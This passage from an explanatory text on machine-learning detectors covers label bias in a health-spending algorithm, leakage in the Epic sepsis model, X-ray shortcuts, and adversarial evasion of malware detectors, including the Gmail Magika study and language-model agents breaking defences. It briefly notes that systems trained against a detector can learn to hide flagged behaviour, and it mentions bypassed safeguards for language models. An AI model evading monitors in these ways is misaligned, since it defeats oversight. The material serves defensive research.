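The algorithm scores each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes than White patients with the same score.

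The gap arose because the designers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict medical spending. It predicted spending well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they received less care, so accurate spending forecasts understated how ill they were.

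To check this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Training label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
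| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same. The three models also performed similarly on ordinary measures. A developer who checked only how well the first model predicted spending would have had no reason to look further.

### Leakage in a sepsis alarm

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that would be unavailable or no longer useful when people need the prediction. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied example. Epic, a US patient-records software company, built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

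The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted features while keeping the weights small. It updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, about every 20 minutes. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. If the score were a true probability, a threshold of 6% would suit a hospital that considers a missed case about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

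The features included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. Accounts of the label differ. Slashdot's *A Hospital Algorithm Designed to Predict a Deadly Condition Misses Most Cases* relays that Epic defined sepsis by when a doctor would bill for treating it. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) write that Epic used lactic acid values from blood tests. Either way, the label depended partly on what clinicians did, since a laboratory reports lactic acid only if somebody orders the test.

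Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depended on the doctors. They used the scores it had already produced for 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they kept the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
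|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first blood culture order | 0.53 | 5.9% | not given |
| Until the first sign of treatment of any kind | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Among patients flagged using only scores from before any order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests, about 5% had sepsis. A hospital would find the same rate by picking patients at random.

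Several accounts misreported the AUROC figures as percentages of patients. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, wrote that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% and then 53%. All three figures are AUROCs, and the middle one is 62% in the original. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases based on all its scores, but 38% based only on scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

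In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. US quality rules encourage this by rewarding hospitals for treating sepsis early. Testing a model on scores from before the patient meets the criteria is therefore less strict than it sounds.

Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, with a median of 22 orders on record instead of 79. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop can be explained without leakage from orders.

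The method may also have contributed to the drop. A patient who never develops sepsis can be scored for days in hospital, which gives more chances of a high score, while the record of a patient with sepsis may stop within hours.

The rest of the drop fits the researchers' suspicion that the model relied on antibiotic orders, but they did not test this directly by retraining it without those orders. Whatever the cause, the model's scores at this hospital carried almost no information about sepsis until doctors had started to act.

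### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Features that reveal nothing about the doctors' suspicions can also mislead a detector. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and other X-rays from an older one, so anything that distinguished the collections predicted the label. Several teams reported high accuracy for detectors trained this way.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what COVID-19 detectors had learned from chest X-rays. They first tested the detectors on new collections of X-rays, where performance dropped. Then they used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image, according to Physics World's *Machine learning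 models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, but not what it has recognised there. The researchers therefore also edited images by hand and used a second model to transform them. If moving a text marker changes the score while the lungs stay the same, the marker must affect the prediction.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a detector at another hospital may not expose every shortcut, because a shortcut can work in new hospitals too. The patient's position is a plausible example. If two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a detector that recognises the position will do well at both. It will fail when a patient is ill but still well enough to stand, which is when an early diagnosis would help most.

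Other medical images contain similar clues, such as pen marks around a suspicious patch of skin, which a detector can use to identify cancer. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested detectors of collapsed lungs on two large X-ray collections and found that they performed worse when images containing chest drains were left out. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a detector that relies on drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. This shortcut is also a leak, like the antibiotic order in the sepsis model. Malware detectors trained on recordings from test machines also learn shortcuts.

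### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Sometimes the training data do not determine whether a model will use a shortcut. Suppose two features, *a* and *b*, have the same value in every training example. Three models that score inputs by *a* alone, by *b* alone and by their average will make identical predictions on those examples and on any test drawn from the same source. Training may produce any of the three, depending on chance details such as the random numbers it starts from. Once *a* and *b* differ in real use, the three models give different scores.

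In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting point, including models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Within each set, the models did about equally well on ordinary test data. But the eye models' performance varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data. The researchers found similar variation in models for skin conditions, medical records and language.

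Underspecification means that the training objective leaves open which of many models that score equally well training will produce. This makes a single successful test less reassuring. A hospital may approve one copy of a detector and later retrain it on the same data with the same code, and the new copy can match the old one's accuracy but fail on patients the old one handled well. Developers can guard against this by testing every copy on cases where the likely clues point to different answers, but they have to think of those cases first.

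### Labels that change after training

Malware labels are unstable because antivirus products often disagree about a new file and revise their verdicts as analysts learn more. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) recorded the verdicts of 65 products on more than 14,000 files every day for a year. Individual products changed their verdicts, sometimes back and forth. Labelling a file malicious when a set number of products flagged it gave steadier results, provided that the number was neither very low nor very high. Certain groups of products tended to agree with each other, so five detections may not be five independent verdicts. Joyce and colleagues therefore required detections from five unrelated products when they labelled the *EMBER2024* collection.

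Training a detector on labels that settled only after the files appeared can make it look better than it is, because those labels leak future information into the training data. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, compared training on the labels available when each file first appeared with training on labels from months later. The later labels raised measured detection by almost 20 percentage points. No operator could achieve that gain on current threats, because the settled labels do not exist yet.

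Label errors do more damage when the target is rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 files are malicious and 0.1% of the harmless ones are wrongly labelled malicious, there will be 999 false labels alongside the 1,000 true ones. About half of the files labelled malicious are then harmless. A perfect detector would flag only the other half, so its sensitivity measured against these labels would be about 50%.

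Although random errors like these still distort the test, they tend to cancel out in a large training set, whereas systematic errors do not. Spending consistently understated how ill Black patients were, so more data of the same kind would only have taught the model that pattern more exactly.

### When the score becomes the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that stops being informative when it becomes a goal. For a detector, the measure is its score against the label. Training raises that score in whatever way works, and developers then choose the version that scores highest.

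Of the three health-spending models, the one that captured the most spending captured the least illness, so a developer who chose by spending would have picked the worst model for the programme's purpose. Similarly, developers who compare sepsis models on scores from the whole hospital stay will favour models that rely most on doctors' orders.

Luck has a similar effect even when the label is right. Suppose each version's test score is the sum of its real quality and independent luck, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, only half of the winning version's lead over the typical version is then real. A fresh test set will reveal this inflated lead but not a wrong label, because it uses the same wrong label.

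The law also applies to the systems a detector monitors. A system trained to get low scores from a detector can learn to hide what the detector flags rather than stop doing it.

### Would a better label have been enough?

Obermeyer and colleagues had good evidence for their conclusion that biases due to labels are fixable. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the spending label with an index of spending and health, while keeping the rest of the model the same, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

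A developer may not have a better label, however, and changing the inputs can also help. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed when a model trained on a proxy label improves if it receives less information. Adding a feature changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

*V* − 2*C*.

Here *V* is the variance that the feature adds to the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and *C* is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, both averaged over everyone. If the label is the true outcome and there is enough data, *C* equals *V*, so the error falls by *V* and extra information never makes predictions worse. With a proxy label, *C* can be smaller than *V* or even negative, and the feature makes predictions worse whenever *C* is less than half of *V*.

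Past spending is such a feature. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one spent more last year because a clinic was close by. The spending helps to predict next year's bills but may reveal little about next year's health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the artificial data that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the original records. They kept future spending as the label and removed past spending and demographics from the inputs, leaving 128 of the 150 features. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. The researchers did not train on a better label, but they still needed one that measured illness to confirm the improvement.

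Besides improving the label, the sepsis model's engineers had to remove antibiotic orders from the inputs or train only on data from before doctors acted. Even if experts had labeled every case correctly, an antibiotic order would still have been an excellent predictor of sepsis, and training would have rewarded the model for using it.

STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* later reported that the company was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, relying less on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train the model on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that version 2 was only slightly less accurate when the test excluded scores from after doctors had recognised sepsis. That result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new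 label, because Epic changed several things at once.

The best label is also unclear. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis that many models use as their label. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 onset perfectly could therefore raise its alarm after a doctor would want to act.

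The amount of leakage a test detects also depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that leaving out predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly under the definition used by Medicare, the US public insurer, but made no difference under two others.

The COVID-19 detectors show most clearly that correct labels may not be enough. Even if a laboratory test had confirmed every diagnosis, the text markers would still have predicted which collection an image came from. Those detectors needed images of infected and healthy patients from the same hospitals and machines. The labels for underspecified models may also be right already, so those models too need different data, or at least different tests.

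### Questions that need a trial

Researchers can examine a detector to learn which inputs change its score, what its label rewards it for predicting and when its information becomes available, but they have to study it in use to learn how people respond to its alarms and whether that response helps. After the Michigan results appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and reported benefits for patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, compared emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's sepsis warning with patients who received usual care. The first group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

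Both findings could be true, because a warning that only repeats one doctor's suspicion may still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act faster. An accurate early warning may also change nothing if staff have no time to respond. Researchers can tell whether an alarm helps only by comparing similar patients with and without it.

The health systems that used the health-spending algorithm assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most from extra care. Neither spending nor a count of illnesses measures that gain. Some very sick patients may already receive all the care that could help them, while extra care might keep someone with a single badly controlled disease out of hospital. A better label can identify sicker patients, but finding those whom the extra-care programme would help requires comparing people who enter it with similar people who do not.

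## Experiments with adversarial inputs

In an attack experiment, researchers alter inputs that a trained detector classifies correctly and measure the share it then misclassifies, called the attack success rate. This rate depends on how much the researchers know about the detector, which changes they allow themselves and which inputs they start with. One malware detector described below misclassified 100% of inputs under one attack and 13% under another.

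### How a gradient attack works

Most of these attacks use the model's gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the model's output would change if each feature rose slightly. An attacker uses it to adjust the input so that the model makes more mistakes, leaving the model itself unchanged. Training programs also compute gradients, but they use them to reduce mistakes by adjusting the model rather than the examples.

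Suppose a detector adds up 10,000 features, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and flags any input with a total above 0. A malicious input has a total of 3. The attacker subtracts 0.05 from every feature with a positive weight and adds 0.05 to every feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the total by 0.0005, but together they lower it by 5, to −2, and the detector lets the input through. With 100 features instead of 10,000, the same changes would lower the total by 0.05.

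The fast gradient sign method applies this idea to any model that has a gradient. With *x* for the input, *y* for its true label, *J* for the model's loss and ε for the largest change allowed to any feature, the altered input is

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*)).

The gradient ∇*J* shows which way to change each feature to raise the loss. For a malicious input, a higher loss means a lower score. A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step can fail to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, starts from a random point within the limit and takes many small steps. After each step, it moves any feature that is past the limit back to the limit and recomputes the gradient.

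elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 versions of a detector that looks for attacks in network traffic. Networks with more layers were easier to fool, and so, for the most part, were networks with more features, as the arithmetic above would suggest. A shallow network with few features resisted attack better than deeper networks that had trained on attacked inputs. But the researchers used only gradient-based attacks, so other attacks might still work on the simple network. Having few features also has a price. When they cut the features from 123 to 12, the one-layer network's recall (another name for sensitivity) on unaltered traffic fell from 99.98% to 94.65%.

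### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the loss after the worst allowed change:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

As in the definition of robust error, Δ is the set of allowed changes and E averages over inputs. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack. At each step, it runs PGD on a batch of examples against the current model, then adjusts the model to give the altered examples their correct labels. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the adjusted model.

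Adversarial training works to a degree. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the best-known version of the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs, changing each pixel by up to 3% of its range. The network still classified 47% of them correctly. That is far below the 95% an ordinary network achieves on unaltered photographs, but most of the other defences they tested fell below 10%.

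Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack at every step. It also protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training, and malware authors are not limited to those changes.

### Changing a file that must still work

An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change the list of numbers that represents a file, but then has to produce a real file to send. With images, this is a small step because the features are computed smoothly from the pixels, so the attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels. With software, the attacker can't follow the gradient back to the code. If the gradient shows that switching on a feature for a particular function call would help, the attacker must add code that contains the call, which will also switch on other features.

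*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four requirements for an attack on real objects. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. The changed object must keep its function, and it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive ordinary processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code from a program. Several earlier attacks on malware detectors failed at least one of these requirements. One added permissions that an app never used, which a simple check could find and remove.

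The researchers then built an attack on Android malware that met all four. It copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, choosing pieces that moved the score towards "harmless" and arranging them so that the added code never ran. They tested it on DREBIN, a well-known detector that adds up weighted features, and on a hardened version that spreads its weights so that an attacker has to change more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the attacker had full knowledge of both models.

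The attack succeeded on every malicious app it managed to rebuild. This excludes apps on which the code-copying tool crashed, which the researchers attributed to bugs in the tool. Most apps took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than about 33 minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone but could not test every function. The attack also only had to evade the model, whereas a real app store runs other checks.

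The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features. But the altered apps were similar in size and complexity whichever detector the attacker targeted, because one piece of copied code can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features had made the hardened detector seem safer than it was. The hardened detector also missed more malicious apps before any attack. It caught 4,108 of the 5,952 in the test set, while the original caught 5,330, though different false-positive rates could account for part of that gap.

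One defence against this kind of attack is a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can only raise the score, so an attacker cannot lower it by adding harmless code. Pierazzi and colleagues note that one built by other researchers for Windows malware raised many false alarms, and its detection rate fell by 13% on average.

Attacks that use physical objects face further difficulties. In a test on face recognition that Pierazzi and colleagues analyse, the attackers printed patterned eyeglass frames so that a model would misidentify the wearer. They could use only colours that a printer can reproduce, the pattern had to work as the head turned, and the colours had to blend smoothly enough for the frames to pass as ordinary glasses. The attack was still sensitive to lighting and to the distance from the camera. The wearer does not control the camera, and so cannot set every pixel the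 model receives, as an attacker who alters a digital image can.

### The Gmail study

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail sorts the attachments first. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware. Other software then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in it, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Magika, a neural network that does part of this sorting. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that does not look for PDF malware, so the attacker does not have to fool the PDF scanner.

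Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail was using the same parameters. Anyone, including the researchers, most of whom worked at Google, therefore had white-box access to a model in a live product. Magika's developers had acknowledged that it was not built to resist attacks, but Gmail added it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack used the gradient to find the bytes with the most influence, tried other values for them, kept the change that helped most and repeated. In a preliminary test on 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases. The researchers ignored whether the altered files would still open.

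They then altered files in seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, changing only bytes that do not affect how a file works, such as comments and internal names. Changing up to 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases, and changing more made it do so every time.

That 90% is the rate at which the researchers misled Magika. It is not the rate at which they got malware through Gmail. For the whole chain they gave a single demonstration, with the Gmail team's permission, under these conditions:

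- They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it.
- They altered the PDF to mislead older, rule-based file-type tools as well as Magika.
- They removed the .pdf extension from its name. Gmail seemed to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's verdict, and it refused files ending in .exe outright.

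Gmail delivered the PDF to a second account that the researchers controlled. It opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a Linux operating system that can recognise a PDF by its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add the extension back, and some people would not open a file without one.

#### Looking for a defence

The obvious remedy was to replace the published parameters with secret ones, but an attacker could still train substitute models from the public code and craft files to fool them that might also fool Gmail's secret model. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random start, 10-byte attacks built on one substitute succeeded 35% of the time. Attacks that fooled many substitutes at once succeeded almost as often as attacks built on the secret model itself.

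The researchers tried three other defences: a different network design, a secret choice of which bytes the model reads, and a public model trained so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the secret model's. Each failed in the same way, helping against an attacker with one substitute model but much less against an attacker with many. Adversarial training made the model less accurate on ordinary files, and at Gmail's scale even a small loss affects millions of people. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15.

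The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method normally applied for ten or more rounds. More rounds would hide the file's patterns from the model as well as from the attacker. Without the key, an attacker has to train substitute models on differently scrambled data. Even with 512 substitutes, changing 50 bytes misled the defended model only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

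Scrambling accounts for only part of the drop in the attack's success rate, from 90% with 13 changed bytes to 20% with 50. The earlier attacker had the actual model and the later one had only substitutes, so some of the improvement came from keeping the model secret. Attackers can also change far more than 50 bytes. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file, and enough random changes can mislead even the defended model. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could send a very large number of test files, might also succeed.

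Nasr and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest component, not to make it impossible to fool. They conclude more broadly that the security of a whole system can depend on a model that does not detect malware. The rule about file extensions supports this conclusion. Although it was far cruder than Magika, it protected users from any malicious PDF that kept its normal name, because it did not rely on Magika's verdict.

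### Attacks on detectors that adapt to drift

Operators retrain malware detectors regularly because malware changes, but most attack experiments use a detector trained once. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked one updated every month. The detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and learns features that look alike in old and new programs. The researchers trained it on malware from March to May 2024, updated it each month from July to November with 500 newly labelled files, and tested each updated version on the following month's malware.

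The experiments used two attacks. The white-box attack, PGD, made tiny changes to every pixel of the image, so the altered image might not correspond to a working program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, rewrote the program itself while preserving what it did. It had no access to the detector's internals, but after each attempt it used the detector's confidence score to choose the next change.

The researchers used harmless files from the original training period to set the detector's threshold for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. At all three settings, PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, while MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time on average. They then tried adversarial training with each attack. The table averages the results over the five test months and three false-positive settings. The PGD column uses the larger of two limits on pixel changes, about 3% of a pixel's range.

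| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, larger changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of training helped against the attack it used but did little or nothing against the other. Even against the same attack, the protection covered only a narrow range of sizes. The model trained on small pixel changes let through 3.2% of attacks of that size, but 75.9% of attacks with changes four times as large.

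The last row shows that an attack success rate can be misleading. Li and colleagues counted successes only among files that all nine models detected before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the malware that a model misses without any attack. If the same success rates applied to all the malware each model detects, the undefended detector would still catch about 61% of programs altered by MalGuise (70.3% × 0.871), while the model with the lowest attack success rate in the MalGuise column would catch about 30%. That model also took 18.4 hours to train for each update, compared with about 15 minutes for the undefended one.

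The 13% figure is also a poor measure of MalGuise in general, because the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the researchers ran it on an older detector that reads raw bytes. They think AdvDA resists the attack better because its image network responds mainly to broad patterns, while MalGuise changes a few small areas.

Li and colleagues suggest running models trained against different attacks side by side and flagging a file if any model flags it, but they have not yet tested this. Two models with false-positive rates of 1% each could together reach 2%. To avoid the extra false alarms, the operator would have to raise both thresholds and lose some sensitivity.

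### Why defences have looked stronger than they were

A single working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with existing attacks, but those attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's safety.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients: they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attackers that each defence's designers had set. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

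Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model is no safer, because a slightly larger change still moves the pixel to another level. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by applying the rounding when they computed the model's output and ignoring it when they computed the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but over many steps it is good enough to find an input that fools the model.

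Other defences changed the input at random, so the gradient differed each time. The researchers averaged it over many random draws. Still other defences passed the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. For these, the researchers rewrote the problem to avoid those rounds.

They also listed warning signs that anyone can look for in a published test:

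- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes do not raise it to 100%.

Each of these means that the attack is performing below its potential. With unlimited changes, for instance, the attacker could replace the picture altogether.

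These mistakes continued long after 2018. SABRE is a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024. SABRE's developers reported 93% accuracy under changes large enough to turn any picture solid grey, which no real classifier could achieve. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced the problem to the code that tested the defence. The code used the approximation that Athalye and colleagues had invented for steps without a useful gradient. SABRE had a useful gradient, so the approximation only weakened the attack. Changing one line of code reduced SABRE's accuracy under attack to 0%. Its developers released three revised versions, and Carlini defeated each of them on the CIFAR-10 photographs with another one-line change. The last change added a minus sign, which made the attack step in the opposite direction.

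SABRE is an extreme case of a common failure. By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than 30 peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes the same problem in safeguards for language models. Its attacks bypassed 12 recent ones, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

A small group of researchers did much of this work. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the Gmail study, the analysis of the 2018 defences and the SABRE paper. Relying on so few people is less of a concern here than it might be in other fields, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered inputs through the model.

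### Language models as attackers

Breaking a published defence takes an expert's time, so many defences are never seriously attacked. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break defences instead. They searched about 612,000 papers for image defences with published code, selected 211 and tried to run them. Most no longer ran, usually because they depended on outdated software. The final benchmark has 51 defences from 46 papers and 24 simplified ones from an online course.

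For each defence, the language model receives the code and 1,000 images and has to alter the images within a fixed limit. It breaks the defence if the altered images reduce the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The researchers gave the language model tools for running code and split the work into four stages: run the defence, obtain a usable gradient, try a one-step attack and extend it to many steps.

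| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the version that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025. The exercises use the same kinds of defence as the research papers, rewritten to be easy to read, so the gap between the columns mostly reflects how hard it is to work with messy code. In the first round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running, obtained a gradient for 22 and broke 11. When it had a gradient but still failed, it had usually not recognised that the gradient was obfuscated.

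These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what newer ones can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms, which beat more than 30 existing methods in tests on language models. The cost of an expert's time also matters less and less. In the first round, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

A defence that the agents fail to break may still be weak, since a human expert might break it. But anyone who proposes a new defence can now use the agents to attack it with little effort before publishing.

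### What an attack success rate predicts

The main objection to these experiments is that they assume the attacker knows too much about the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy concede this about their own study, since outsiders can rarely see or query a company's intrusion detector and so could not compute its gradient. They reply that a detector that withstands such a strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

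That reply supports claims that a detector is robust, but not claims that it is in danger, because outsiders may be unable to repeat a successful white-box attack. Even the claim of robustness holds only if the white-box attack was carried out well. The 2018 defences seemed to survive the strongest attacker because the gradient was useless, and an attacker who ignored the gradient could sometimes do better.

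Google had published Magika, the model that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so attackers had direct access to it. Keeping it private would not have been enough to stop them, since they could have trained substitutes. Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals have seldom used gradient-based attacks against real products, and the usual explanation is that easier methods work. But they argue that in Gmail's case, fooling Magika was easier than disguising the malware itself.

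There are many degrees of access to a detector between full and none. MalGuise counts as a black-box attack, but it needs the detector's confidence score after every attempt. An operator whose detector returns only a verdict faces a weaker attacker than the one in the experiment.

A successful attack proves that the weakness exists and that anyone with the same access could exploit it until the operator changes the system. The success rate does not show how much real malware will get through, because that also depends on how many senders will adopt the attack, which laboratory experiments cannot measure. If an attack works 90% of the time but only 1% of malware senders use it, it adds at most 0.9 percentage points to the share of malware that the detector misses. If every sender used it, the detector would miss at least 90% of malware.

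A low success rate can understate the risk from an attack. An attacker with 100 different malicious programs may need only one to evade the detector. If each has a 5% chance and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99%.

Success rates are more useful for comparing defences, provided that the files, the attack and the false-positive rate are the same and that the comparison includes how much unaltered malware each detector catches. Even then, they measure a detector's performance at only one point in time. Pierazzi and colleagues mixed apps from different dates in their training and test data to ensure that their attack, and not the natural evolution of malware, caused the failures. In use, a detector trained on last year's apps would miss some of this year's malware even without an attack.

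## Tests on data from later times and other places

Detectors also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them, because new programs, machines and writing differ from the examples they learned from. The domain-adaptation bound gives only an upper limit on this loss. Researchers measure the loss itself by training a detector on one part of a labelled collection and testing it on data from a later period or a different source.

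### Why a random split flatters a detector

Ten-fold cross-validation is a common way to test a model on old data. Researchers shuffle the collection, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. The resulting performance estimate is sound if future inputs will resemble the collection, but malware changes too fast for that. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts members of nearly every family into both the training and the test data. The detector is then tested mostly on relatives of programs it was trained on.

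Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families it has seen and 30% of malware from new ones. The detector will score about 95% on a shuffled test. If half of next year's malware comes from new families, it will catch 62.5% of that year's malware.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test of a malware detector:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
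- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must have the same range of dates. If the harmless apps are newer, a model can pick them out by functions that Android added recently, and it will seem to detect malware when it is really detecting age.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in use. Estimates for Android ran from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers chose 10%. Developers may still train on whatever share works best.

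The researchers applied the rules to 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive. The apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, and 12,735 of them were malicious. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. The researchers left out apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of the archive, which probably made the test easier than real use.

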